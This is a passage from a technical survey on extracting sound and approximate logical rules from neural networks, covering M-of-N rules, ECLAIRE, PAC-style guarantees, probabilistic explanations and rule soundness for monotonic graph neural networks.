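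The merging stage also produces a third rule, "if not F, then G". It is sound on this domain only because F is never false, and the covering stage discards it as useless. In the isolated unit, G is never active without F, so the rule is wrong whenever it fires. A program that wrongly assumed F was always true could therefore accept the rule.

Restricting the domain can also leave more than one shortest rule set, even for a monotonic network. If inputs a and b always have the same value, a network that depends on a can have the rule "if a, then active" or the rule "if b, then active", which are equally short and both true.

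### Borrowing words from background knowledge

Rules can also become shorter if they use concepts that the network's inputs lack. Labaf, Hitzler and Evans, in *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge*, give an example with two extracted rules:

- If it is an apple and it is ripe, then it can be harvested.
- If it is a banana and it is ripe, then it can be harvested.

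Given the background knowledge that apples and bananas are fruit, the single rule "if it is a fruit and it is ripe, then it can be harvested" can replace separate rules for ripe apples and ripe bananas. The new rule set counts as equivalent to the original if, combined with the background knowledge, it gives the same outputs on every input.

The merge works only if the network treats all fruit the same way. If the background knowledge also classed lemons as fruit, and the network had an input for lemons but no rule for harvesting them, the shorter rule would not hold for the network.

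Labaf and colleagues restrict the background knowledge in two ways. It can't contain the network's outputs, because it could then produce the answers without the network. It also can't contain rules that derive the network's inputs. Suppose a network has separate inputs for "sparrow" and "bird", and an output that is active exactly when "bird" is on. If the background knowledge includes the rule that sparrows are birds, the extracted rules will derive the output whenever "sparrow" is on, even if "bird" is off, so no rule set can match the network on every input.

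Under these restrictions, the background knowledge amounts to a list of definitions. "Fruit" is a name for "apple or banana", so the rule's soundness doesn't depend on whether that definition is botanically correct. But readers will misunderstand the rule if the word normally means something else.

Using definitions to shorten a rule set helps only when the reader already knows the definitions or many rules share them. In the fruit example, one rule and two definitions replace two rules. Labaf and colleagues' largest example reduces eight rules to four, but the new rules rely on four of the five rules in its background knowledge. Labaf and colleagues hoped to take definitions from the large public collections of structured facts on the web.

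The reduced rule set is not unique here either, even though the networks are monotonic and the rules contain no "not". Suppose the background knowledge also defines "edible" as "ripe apple or ripe banana". Then "if it is edible, then it can be harvested" is another equivalent rule set, as are the original two rules together, and all three rule sets are reduced.

The uniqueness proof fails at its first step when one condition implies another. It requires an input where one rule's conditions are true and all other conditions are false, but every apple is a fruit, so no input can satisfy "apple" without also satisfying "fruit". A rule about ripe fruit and a rule about edible things can therefore fire on exactly the same inputs without sharing a condition.

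The number of possible reduced rule sets can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. If a single rule has n conditions and the background knowledge provides two new names for each, choosing one name per condition gives 2ⁿ reduced rule sets, which is over a million for twenty conditions. They all have the same length, so the best choice is the one whose words the reader knows.

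## How much smaller do rule sets become when the guarantee is weakened?

Exact editing can shrink a rule set only to the smallest one that still matches the network, and for some networks that set has hundreds of thousands of rules. Reducing it further means accepting rules that are sometimes wrong.

Allowing rules to be wrong occasionally can make a rule set hundreds of times smaller. A threshold unit that is active when at least ten of its twenty inputs are true needs 184,756 sound rules. If we instead split the inputs into two groups of ten and write one rule for every choice of five inputs from the same group, we get 504 rules with five conditions each. These rules cover every case in which the unit is active, because when ten inputs are true, at least five of them must be in the same group. If all input combinations are equally likely, each rule is right 94% of the times it fires.

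The rule set as a whole does much worse, agreeing with the unit on only 73% of the inputs, because the rules make their mistakes on different inputs and the mistakes add up. The error rate of single rules is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a set of hundreds of rules.

### Averaging the weights

The M-of-N method that Towell and Shavlik published in 1993 shortens rules by treating similar weights as equal:

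1. It groups a unit's inputs by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. It gives every input in a group the group's average weight.
3. It deletes groups that seem not to matter.
4. It retrains the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
5. It writes each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and, where possible, turns this into M-of-N rules.

In one of their examples, a unit ends up with four inputs of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1. If the threshold is 11, the four low-weight inputs never matter, because all of them plus one high-weight input total only 10.5, while two high-weight inputs alone total 12.2. The unit's rule therefore simplifies to "2 of 3" high-weight inputs.

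Averaging the weights breaks equivalence. Suppose a unit has weights of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 on the inputs a, b and c, and a threshold of 3.95. With the average weight of 2.0, any two inputs reach the threshold, so the method gives the rule "2 of {a, b, c}". But b and c together reach only 3.9, so the rule is wrong when only those two are true. Step 3 can also introduce errors, because one of its tests deletes a group if switching it off doesn't change the unit's state on any training example.

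For the promoter problem, the method reduced a network of about 3,000 links to nine rules. Towell and Shavlik compared it with SUBSET, their version of an older approach that searches for sets of weights large enough to activate each unit. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter problem, and 364 rules for a second DNA problem, finding splice junctions. The table shows how often the rules agreed with the network on the training examples.

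| Problem | Method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

The 99% must be slightly too high, since an overall figure can't exceed both of its parts.

Comparing nine rules with 322 overstates the gain in readability, because several of the nine are weighted sums over groups of DNA positions, and Towell and Shavlik call them "somewhat murky". The comparison also doesn't show how many extra rules soundness requires, because SUBSET was approximate too. Towell and Shavlik capped the number of rules it could find for each unit, and they note that a closer copy of the network would take many more rules.

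The last column matters most for checking a network. The promoter task has only two classes, so when the network is wrong, rules that disagree with it are right. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes small weights that had overfitted the training data. This makes the rules a good replacement for the network, but they don't reproduce most of its mistakes.

### Putting a price on complexity

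Odense and d'Avila Garcez made the trade-off explicit. Their search gives each M-of-N rule a score and keeps the rule with the lowest:

score = error + β × complexity

The error is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree. To measure complexity, the program counts the literals the rule would have as ordinary if-then rules, takes the logarithm, and divides it by the largest value possible for a neuron with the same number of inputs. With β = 0 only accuracy counts, and a larger β favours shorter rules. To keep the search fast, the program sorts a neuron's inputs by the size of their weights and tries only rules of the form "M of the first N".

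For one neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, raising β produced three rules in turn:

| Rule | Equivalent ordinary rules | Printed error | Probable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 1,287 | 0.025% | 2.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 0.043% | 4.3% |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.13% | 13% |

The printed errors are probably fractions with a stray percent sign. Odense and d'Avila Garcez mention 1,000 test images for this dataset, and one mistake on 1,000 images is an error of 0.1%. They also print an error of 0.013% for the final layer of a digit classifier, but their results table gives an accuracy of 98.7%, which is an error of 1.3%, or 0.013 as a fraction.

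The final layer of that digit classifier shows the largest saving. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 lowered the average complexity from 0.7 to 0.06 and the accuracy from 99.6% to 98.7%. Expressed as ordinary rules, a typical rule shrinks from roughly 10²⁷ literals to about 200. However, the conditions refer to the 128 neurons of the previous layer, so a reader still has to find out what those neurons respond to. The search found no accurate rules for that layer at any level of complexity.

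### Trees fitted to the network's answers

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which can handle networks with many layers. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the values of that layer's neurons, and turns the tree into rules. For each rule, it then fits another tree that predicts from the original inputs whether the rule's conditions hold. The final set contains the rules from all layers, and they vote on the answer.

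The older method DeepRED and its faster version, REM-D, work back one layer at a time and replace each of a rule's conditions separately, so the number of rules can multiply as it does in CoOp's substitutions. ECLAIRE avoids this by replacing all of a rule's conditions at once. But its decision trees only have to fit the training examples, so none of the resulting rules is proven sound.

The table gives averages over five runs. The plain tree is a decision tree fitted directly to the network's answers.

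| Task | ECLAIRE: rules | Fidelity | REM-D: rules | Fidelity | Plain tree: rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 87 | 91.4% | 3,337 | 88.2% | 1 | 53.0% |
| Breast cancer, immune markers | 48 | 94.7% | 1,573 | 92.3% | 22 | 93.0% |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 30 | 89.4% | 71 | 89.4% | 13 | 89.3% |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 396 | 87.4% | 3,617 | 81.1% | 58 | 85.4% |
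| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 1,485 | 94.6% | 1,183 | 87.3% | 151 | 94.1% |
| Letters | 1,219 | 55.7% | 13,144 | 4.0% | 468 | 60.3% |

Giving up proof does not by itself make a rule set short. In the XOR task, the correct answer depends only on whether exactly one of the first two features is above one half, so four rules can cover both answers. ECLAIRE used 87 rules and still failed to match 8.6% of the network's answers. The plain tree found nothing in this task, but in the other five tasks it had far fewer rules than ECLAIRE and was at most two percentage points less faithful.

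An approximate rule set can often shrink further with little loss of fidelity. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that halving the training data ECLAIRE used could cut the number of rules by about half while lowering fidelity by no more than half a percentage point.

In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) deleted most of the rules they extracted. They fitted a tree to a network that diagnoses breast cancer and kept the four of its 14 rules that contributed most to the predictions. For a diabetes network, they kept eight of 31 rules.

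| Task | Network's accuracy | All rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

These figures measure agreement with the diagnoses. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity to the network but report no value for it, and accuracy limits it only loosely. The four breast cancer rules could agree with the network on between 86% and 98% of patients, and the eight diabetes rules on between 50% and 96%.

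### Probably approximately correct

Random tests can give a weaker guarantee than soundness. The error ε is the highest share of wrong answers a user will accept, and the confidence 1 − δ is the chance that the test procedure doesn't approve anything with a higher share of wrong answers.

Suppose a rule is wrong on at least 1% of the inputs it covers. It passes one random test with probability at most 0.99, and 300 independent tests with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. If the rule passes all 300, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. The tests are easy to produce, because a program can hold the rule's conditions fixed and choose the remaining features at random.

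The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network, which is a major advantage over proof. But the rule can still have many exceptions. With thirty binary inputs, a rule with ten conditions covers about a million combinations, so an error rate just under 1% allows about 10,000 counterexamples.

The rule also has to be chosen before the tests. If someone tests 100 bad rules, about five may pass by luck, so the 95% confidence no longer applies to a rule chosen because it passed. Correcting for this by showing, with 95% joint confidence, that all 100 rules meet the 1% limit takes 757 tests per rule instead of 300.

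Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, apply this reasoning to whole trees. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An extraction program effectively chooses among all the trees it could have built, so the sample has to be large enough to expose every bad one. If H is the number of possible trees and the chosen tree makes no mistakes on the sample, the required sample size is

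m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With H = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives the 300 tests for a single rule.

They tested the method on language models that fill a blank with "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, birthplace and occupation. They set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.1, for 90% confidence that the tree agrees with the model on at least 80% of sentences. This guarantee required 132 sentences for trees with three decisions and 329 for trees with eighteen.

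Their template allows only 360 different sentences, so running the model on all of them would have given certainty for little more work. Allowing up to 15 mistakes on the sample raises the required number of sentences to 479, which is more than the template can produce. That figure is also doubtful, because the proof for trees that make mistakes leaves out a factor for the number of ways to choose which examples are wrong. With that factor included, the standard argument requires more than 479 sentences.

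The guarantee covers the tree as a whole, not its individual rules. The most frequently extracted rule was "if the occupation is nurse, then she". Nurses appear in 45 of the 360 sentences, or 12.5%, so a tree could be wrong about every nurse and still be within the 20% limit. Running the model on those 45 sentences would prove or refute the rule.

### The inputs behind the percentage

A probabilistic guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the test inputs. If users, patients or attackers supply inputs from a different distribution, the guarantee no longer limits the error rate.

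Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the final layer of a digit classifier with their most complex M-of-N rules, which matched that layer with 99.6% accuracy on ordinary test images. They then made 1,000 images with small changes designed to fool the network. The network got all of them wrong, but the rules classified 376 correctly, so the rules agreed with the network on at most 62.4% of these images. The rules' greater resistance is welcome in a classifier, but a reader of the rules would have underestimated how easy the network was to fool.

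A rule that is sound in Wurm's sense doesn't have this problem, but its proof must cover unusual inputs as fully as common ones.

### Shorter reasons for single predictions

Explanations of single predictions offer the clearest comparison on the same network. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, looked for features that fix a prediction with high probability instead of certainty. On binarized neural networks, whose weights and hidden values are all +1 or −1, these explanations were one third to two thirds shorter than proved ones. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) reports that probabilistic explanations can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest proved ones.

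*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* uses a toy boosted-tree model that classifies animals to show how an explanation can fail when conditions are missing. Anchor explained the model's classification of a pit viper as a reptile with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The proved explanation has six conditions, including a tail and no legs, which exclude the toad.

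Anchor has a probabilistic guarantee. *MAnchors* (2025) explains that Anchor looks for a rule whose precision, the share of covered inputs that get the same prediction, is above a chosen level with a chosen confidence. Anchor draws its test inputs from a distribution tied to the example it is explaining, so the toad doesn't contradict that guarantee.

Weaker explanations can be harder to minimise. Adding a condition to a sound rule keeps it sound, so a program can remove conditions one at a time and stop when removing any other would make the rule unsound. Adding a condition to a probabilistic rule can make it less accurate. In unit G, the rule "if F, then G" is right on five of the eight inputs it covers, but "if F and not E, then G" is right on only one of four. A program may therefore have to examine many combinations of conditions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that, as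 a result, finding a minimal probabilistic explanation for a decision tree is NP-hard, while finding a minimal proved one takes polynomial time.

Izza and colleagues settle for explanations from which no single condition can be removed. In earlier experiments on decision trees, 99.8% of such explanations were fully minimal.

### From proved explanations to unproved rules

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) uses proofs in the first part of its method but not in the rest. It studies simple graph convolution networks (SGCs), which classify each node in a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. In the Cora dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the links are citations and the features are words.

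An SGC has no activation functions between its layers, so each class score is a plain weighted sum, and the worst case is as easy to calculate as it is for unit G. For each paper, the program finds a minimal set of words, in that paper or in papers up to two links away, that guarantees the predicted class even if all other words are removed. The guarantee covers only removing words, not adding them.

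The program then fits one decision tree to all these explanations. A condition in the tree has the form "this word appears in the node's explanation, in a paper one link away". Nothing proves that the tree's rules hold for every node, and Cavalcante and Rocha say that they carry no certificate. They compare them with rules from LogicXGNN, a method by Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, on the same SGCs and with the same limit on tree depth:

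| Dataset | New method: rules | Fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 6 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| Cora | 77 | 90.7% | 318 | 78.6% |
| Citeseer | 72 | 83.5% | 445 | 76.6% |
| PubMed | 31 | 99.9% | 153 | 69.7% |

On the three citation datasets, the new rules are fewer and more faithful than LogicXGNN's. But LogicXGNN's published experiments are mainly on classifying whole graphs, so its scores on single nodes may understate what it can do.

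Unusually, the new rules also cannot predict the network's answer from the words alone, because their conditions refer to a node's explanation, which the program can compute only after the network has predicted a class. The conditions may even reveal the predicted class, since an explanation for one class favours words that count towards that class. Geng and colleagues complain that researchers often measure fidelity in an intermediate vocabulary instead of in terms of the data that users see, and the same objection applies to the 90.7% for Cora.

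Neither this comparison nor ECLAIRE's experiments include a sound rule set, so they can't show how many rules a soundness guarantee would have added. Measuring this directly would require extracting a complete sound rule set and an approximate one from the same trained network, in the same rule language, and counting the rules in each. The NN2Rules "Support" lists come close, but they give up completeness and keep every rule sound.

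### When a short, imperfect rule is the better one

The first argument for approximation is that few people would read a very long explanation, even one that is proved correct. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* cites a paper by the psychologist George Miller for the view that explanations with more than nine features are probably too large for people. Cavalcante and Rocha's proved explanations for Cora have a median of 32 word-and-paper pairs, and the longest has 2,426.

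Approximate methods can also be applied to networks for which nobody can extract complete sound rules. In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from ResNet, a large image classifier. One rule recognises a dog by its nose, legs and ears. People had to look at the relevant image regions to name these concepts, so a verifier has no precise condition on the pixels to check. The rule may still give a useful first idea of how the network works.

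Rules with a weaker guarantee tend to miss the network's own mistakes. A method that fits common inputs well loses little fidelity by ignoring rare ones, and the network's mistakes are often among the rare ones. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules reproduced only 10% of the network's mistakes on promoters. This may not matter to someone who reads the rules to learn about a subject, but an engineer looking for the fault behind an accident would not find it in the rules.

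Approximate rules can mislead even when they are precise on average. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* reports that more than 99% of Anchor's explanations failed somewhere in the input space on two datasets, and more than 80% did on two others. A reader can't tell from a rule whether its exceptions are harmless edge cases or, in a medical setting, a group of patients.

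If a model is small enough for a solver, a short rule can be the first step towards a proved one. The tool in that paper checks an explanation and, if the explanation fails, looks for a proved replacement. The user then learns which conditions the short rule lacked, such as having a tail and having no legs, which separate the pit viper from the toad.

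## Which sound rules can be extracted from graph neural networks?

Most of the networks discussed so far take a fixed list of inputs, so a rule can name each input. A graph neural network accepts graphs of any size, so a rule about it needs variables to cover entities that are not yet in the graph.

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities with labels and links between them. Suppose one such graph contains the facts that Ann has a child called Ben and that Ben has a child called Cleo. Anyone who reads this can add that Ann is Cleo's grandparent. The general rule is

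hasChild(x, z) ∧ hasChild(z, y) → grandparentOf(x, y)

The variables x, y and z can stand for any entities. Rules of this form are called Datalog rules. To apply a rule, a program finds every way of replacing the variables with entities so that all the conditions are facts in the graph, and adds the resulting conclusion each time. Basic Datalog has no "not", so adding facts to a graph never removes a conclusion.

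Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, and a common use of graph neural networks is to predict the missing facts.

### How a graph network makes a prediction

A graph neural network gives each entity a list of numbers, which at first record its labels as ones and zeros. Each layer updates these numbers by combining them with those of the entity's neighbours. The network aggregates the neighbours' numbers separately for each kind of link, usually by taking their sum, maximum or mean. It then applies weights, a bias and an activation function. Each number in the last layer is an output channel that scores one label, and the network predicts that label if the score reaches a threshold.

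A one-layer network that looks for grandparents could use this score:

score(x) = 2 · (1 if x is labelled "parent", otherwise 0) + 3 · (number of x's children labelled "parent")

The network predicts "grandparent" when the score is at least 5. If Ann and Ben are both labelled "parent", Ann's score is 2 + 3 = 5, so it predicts that she is a grandparent.

A Datalog rule is sound for a graph neural network if, on every graph, the network predicts every fact that the rule derives. The rule "if x has a child y and y is a parent, then x is a grandparent" is true of real families but unsound for this network. If Ann meets the rule's conditions but her own label is missing from the graph, her score is only 3, which is too low for the network to predict that she is a grandparent.

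### Checking a rule on a few small graphs

No program can test a rule on every graph, because there are infinitely many. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) studies a class of networks for which testing a rule on a few graphs is enough. These networks have no negative weights, aggregate by sum or maximum, and use non-decreasing activation functions with non-negative outputs, such as ReLU. A new fact gives an entity another label or another neighbour, which can't lower a sum or maximum of non-negative numbers, and the weights can't turn an increase into a decrease. The network is therefore monotonic, meaning that adding facts never removes a prediction.

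To check a rule, a program builds the smallest graphs that satisfy the rule's conditions and runs the network on them. Any other graph that satisfies the conditions contains one of these small graphs, though its entities may have different names. Names don't affect the network's output, and additional facts can't lower the score. So if the network predicts the rule's conclusion on all the small graphs, it also predicts it on every other graph that satisfies the conditions.

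There can be several small graphs because two variables may stand for the same entity. Take this rule for the example network:

hasChild(x, y) ∧ parent(y) ∧ hasChild(x, z) ∧ parent(z) → grandparent(x)

Its three variables can coincide in five ways:

| Variables | Smallest graph | Score of x | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| all different | a has children b and c, both parents | 6 | grandparent |
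| x = y | a has children a and b, both parents | 8 | grandparent |
| x = z | a has children a and b, both parents | 8 | grandparent |
| y = z | a has one child b, who is a parent | 3 | none |
| all the same | a is a parent and its own child | 5 | grandparent |

The rule is unsound because of the fourth row, where one child satisfies the conditions for both y and z. Adding the condition y ≠ z removes that row and makes the rule sound. The check includes people who are their own children because the guarantee covers every graph, including graphs that don't describe a possible family.

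Rules need conditions such as y ≠ z because a sum counts neighbours. With a maximum, ten children who are parents would add no more to the score than one. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) describes this difference more generally. Monotonic networks keep their predictions when a graph is mapped into another graph, as long as different entities stay different. If the network aggregates only by maximum, it keeps them even when entities merge. The paper also proves that monotonic networks can express exactly the conditions of a certain logic without "not". That logic can express "has at least two children who are parents" but not "has no children".

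### No sound rules after ordinary training

Ordinary training produces negative weights as well as positive ones. If the example network also subtracts 1 for every child labelled "student", no Datalog rule that concludes "grandparent(x)" can be sound, however many conditions it has. In any graph that satisfies the rule's conditions, we can keep adding children of x who are students. The rule still applies, because adding facts never makes a Datalog condition false, but the score eventually drops below 5.

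Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, call such an output channel unbounded. In a network with several layers, the extra entities can act on x through a chain of links. To test for unbounded channels, Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations per network, each pairing a set of labels with a sequence of link types, and checked whether the combined effect on the score was negative. Finding a negative effect proves that the channel has no sound rules, but a failed search is inconclusive.

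Two-layer networks with sum aggregation were trained to predict missing links. Since a graph network labels entities but doesn't add links, an extra node was created for each pair of entities that already share a fact. A label on that node stands for a link between the two entities.

Some of their datasets should have made sound rules easy to learn. LogInfer, the framework that generated these datasets, applies known rules to an existing knowledge graph and adds the conclusions as facts. The "hier" datasets use rules of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y), such as "if x is y's mother, then x is y's parent". The "sym" datasets use R(x, y) → R(y, x), such as "if x is married to y, then y is married to x". "Superhier" is "hier" with many more added facts. The original graphs come from WordNet (WN), a database of English words, and Freebase (FB), a collection of general facts.

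After ordinary training, every output channel was unbounded on every dataset, so no Datalog rule was sound for any of the networks. Morris and colleagues also trained monotonic networks by setting all negative weights to zero after every training step. The last column shows how many of the rules used to build each dataset were sound for these networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, no negative weights | Original rules that are sound, no negative weights |
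|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WN-sym | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| WN-superhier | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| FB-hier | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| FB-sym | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91% |
| FB-superhier | 98.87% | 99.67% | 52% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is not evidence that a network has learned sound rules, and they doubt how well such networks generalise. The second point is less certain, because a counterexample may require an entity with far more neighbours than any real one has. A network without sound rules could then still follow the original rules on every realistic graph. The result also concerns a variant of the popular R-GCN architecture that sums over neighbours instead of averaging over them as the original does.

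### Setting small weights to zero

Removing every negative weight makes the network monotonic, so it can't learn patterns with exceptions. Morris and colleagues therefore built two more datasets that mix ordinary rules with rules of the form "if R(x, y) and there is no z with S(y, z), then T(x, y)". Adding a fact S(y, z) should cancel the prediction of T(x, y), but a monotonic network never drops a prediction when facts are added.

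Weight clamping is a compromise that sets only the smallest weights to zero, since these affect the output least. After each pass through the training data, the program raises the cut-off until more than a chosen share of the output channels are monotonic, meaning that their values cannot fall when facts are added. The rule check works for each of these channels even if others are not monotonic. The table gives test accuracy, with the number of sound rules of one or two conditions in brackets. "Cup" rules have three conditions arranged in a chain.

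| Training | WN, hierarchy and exceptions | WN, cup and exceptions | NELLv1 | WN18RRv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% (0) | 83.3% (0) | 60.4% (0) | 94.0% (0) |
| Clamped, over 0% of channels | 79.5% (518) | 77.2% (323) | 61.2% (10) | 94.5% (16) |
| Clamped, over 25% | 71.1% (957) | 71.2% (2,043) | 67.4% (805) | 94.1% (296) |
| Clamped, over 50% | 69.6% (3,625) | 66.8% (2,272) | 71.5% (1,064) | 95.2% (225) |
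| No negative weights | 66.9% (3,073) | 62.7% (4,955) | 91.9% (3,326) | 95.2% (688) |

On the two mixed datasets, obtaining sound rules greatly reduced accuracy. Even the mildest clamping lowered it by 9.5 and 6.1 percentage points, and none of the rules used to build the datasets was sound at that level. When the network had no negative weights, about half of the original rules without exceptions were sound. On the second dataset, that network found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its predictions were right. Morris and colleagues infer that it had learned the rules that have exceptions but not the exceptions themselves.

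On the two standard benchmarks, NELLv1 and WN18RRv1, accuracy mostly rose as the number of sound rules increased, but the monotonic networks weren't necessarily better. Most pairs in the validation data shared no fact in the input graph, so the network had no node for them, and few examples were left for choosing a good threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell slightly, from 0.080 to 0.074 on NELLv1 and from 0.120 to 0.114 on WN18RRv1.

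Clamping was too slow for the Freebase datasets, which have many more kinds of links. On the benchmark FB237v1, Morris and colleagues compared only the two extremes, ordinary training and a model with no negative weights. The ordinarily trained model had 68.4% accuracy and no sound rules, while the model with no negative weights had 75.0% accuracy and 13,640 sound one-condition rules.

Rules can also handle exceptions by using "not". *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) extends the correspondence between networks and rules to include rules with negation.

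### Scoring pairs of entities

Most link predictors use a graph network to turn each entity into a list of numbers, rather than creating nodes for pairs of entities. A separate scoring function then uses two entities' lists to score each possible link between them, so the predictor can also score links between entities that share no fact yet.

In *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) extend the soundness check to these models. The scoring function must also be monotonic, meaning that its result never falls when a number in either list rises. Functions that multiply and add, such as RESCAL, meet this condition if their weights are not negative. Distance-based functions, such as TransE, can't meet it because they subtract one entity's numbers from the other's.

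The table shows the results for RESCAL with maximum aggregation.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, monotonic | Sound one-condition rules | Candidates checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 92.7% | 88.6% | 104 | 605 |
| WN-sym | 96.1% | 94.3% | 42 | 605 |
| WN, cup and exceptions | 78.0% | 73.2% | 31 | 605 |
| FB237v1 | 58.8% | 91.0% | 4,797 | 162,000 |
| WN18RRv1 | 91.5% | 95.8% | 52 | 405 |
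| NELLv1 | 58.9% | 70.6% | 144 | 980 |

Monotonicity lowered accuracy by two to five percentage points on the first three datasets and raised it on the other three. The large gain on FB237v1 again needs caution, because the standard model's lower accuracy there may be due mainly to a badly placed threshold. On the validation data, the standard model had an AUPRC of 0.96 and the monotonic model only 0.61. Morris and colleagues suspect that the standard models overfitted.

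Some rules that are true of the world can be sound for these models only if a false rule is sound too. The grandparent rule is one of them. The network calculates Ann's numbers and Cleo's numbers separately. Ann's can reflect that she has a child, and Cleo's that she has a parent, but nothing in either list records that this is the same person. If the rule

hasChild(x, z) ∧ hasChild(z, y) → grandparentOf(x, y)

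is sound for a monotonic network with maximum aggregation and a monotonic scoring function, then so is

hasChild(x, z₁) ∧ hasChild(z₂, y) → grandparentOf(x, y)

The second rule makes everyone who has a child a grandparent of everyone who has a parent.

The scoring function can also add sound rules. DistMult always gives a link and its reverse the same score, so if a sound rule has the conclusion that x has a child y, the same rule with the conclusion reversed, that y has a child x, is also sound.

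### Averages and rules without conditions

Many graph networks aggregate by taking a mean, which isn't monotonic even if all the weights are positive. Suppose the example network uses the share of x's children who are parents instead of their number:

score(x) = 2 · (1 if x is labelled "parent", otherwise 0) + 3 · (share of x's children labelled "parent")

If Ann and her only child, Ben, are both parents, Ann's score is 5. Giving Ann a second child without a label lowers her score to 3.5, which removes the prediction.

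Morris and Horrocks (2025) prove in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* that mean networks without negative weights can have only very simple sound rules. Suppose the rule "if x is a parent and has a child who is a parent, then x is a grandparent" is sound for such a network. The rule still applies if we give x more unlabelled children, so the network must predict "grandparent" even when the share of x's children who are parents is as close to zero as we like. It follows that "if x is a parent and has a child, then x is a grandparent" is also sound. In general, for a broad class of rules without "not", any condition on what a neighbour is like can be dropped, leaving only conditions on x's own labels and the existence of links.

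The proof requires continuous activation functions and a network that predicts a label when the score is at least the threshold. If the score had to be strictly above the threshold, a rule could depend on a single labelled neighbour, because any nonzero share of labelled neighbours would be enough.

Rules of this simple form are easy to check, since running the network on one small graph shows whether a rule is sound. The table gives the average number of sound rules, excluding subsumed ones, across five trained networks per dataset. LUBM is an artificial dataset about universities.

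| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, no negative weights | Sound rules with conditions | Sound rules without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 | 2 |
| WN-hier | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 | 0 |
| WN-sym | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| WN, hierarchy and exceptions | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 | 0 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 | 29 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 | 0 |

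A rule without conditions applies to everything. On LUBM, one such rule was "everything is a publication". Morris and Horrocks trace it to the fact that publications in this dataset have no incoming links. Information travels along the links, so a publication's node receives none. To recognise publications, the network has to predict "publication" for an empty node, one with no labels and no information from neighbours. Without negative weights, labels and neighbours can't bring a node's score below that of an empty node, so the network makes the same prediction for professors and departments. On FB237v1, one unconditional rule makes any two linked entities siblings. The accuracy figures alone would not have revealed these absurd rules.

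WN-sym has the opposite problem. Its facts come from rules such as "if x is married to y, then y is married to x", and the network scored 100% on the test data, yet almost no sound rules existed for it. Morris and Horrocks attribute this to combining mean aggregation with nodes for pairs. The pairs (x, y) and (y, x) have separate nodes, so applying the symmetric rule requires a label from a neighbouring node, and no sound rule for a mean network can rely on such a label. The only sound rules have the form R₁(x, y) ∧ … → R(x, y), with x and y in the same order throughout. With sum aggregation and no negative weights, all the symmetric rules were sound. Morris and Horrocks therefore suggest that a sum or a maximum may work better when someone needs provable rules.

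### How many rules there are, and how much they explain

The number of candidate rules limits how long the extracted rules can be. In the 2025 experiments with scoring functions, the number of candidates with one condition equals 5 times the square of the number of link types, and the number with two conditions equals 68 times the cube of the number of link types. WN18RRv1 has nine link types, which gives 405 candidates with one condition and 49,572 with two. FB237v1 has 180 link types, so it would have about 397 million candidates with two conditions, and Morris and colleagues checked only those with one.

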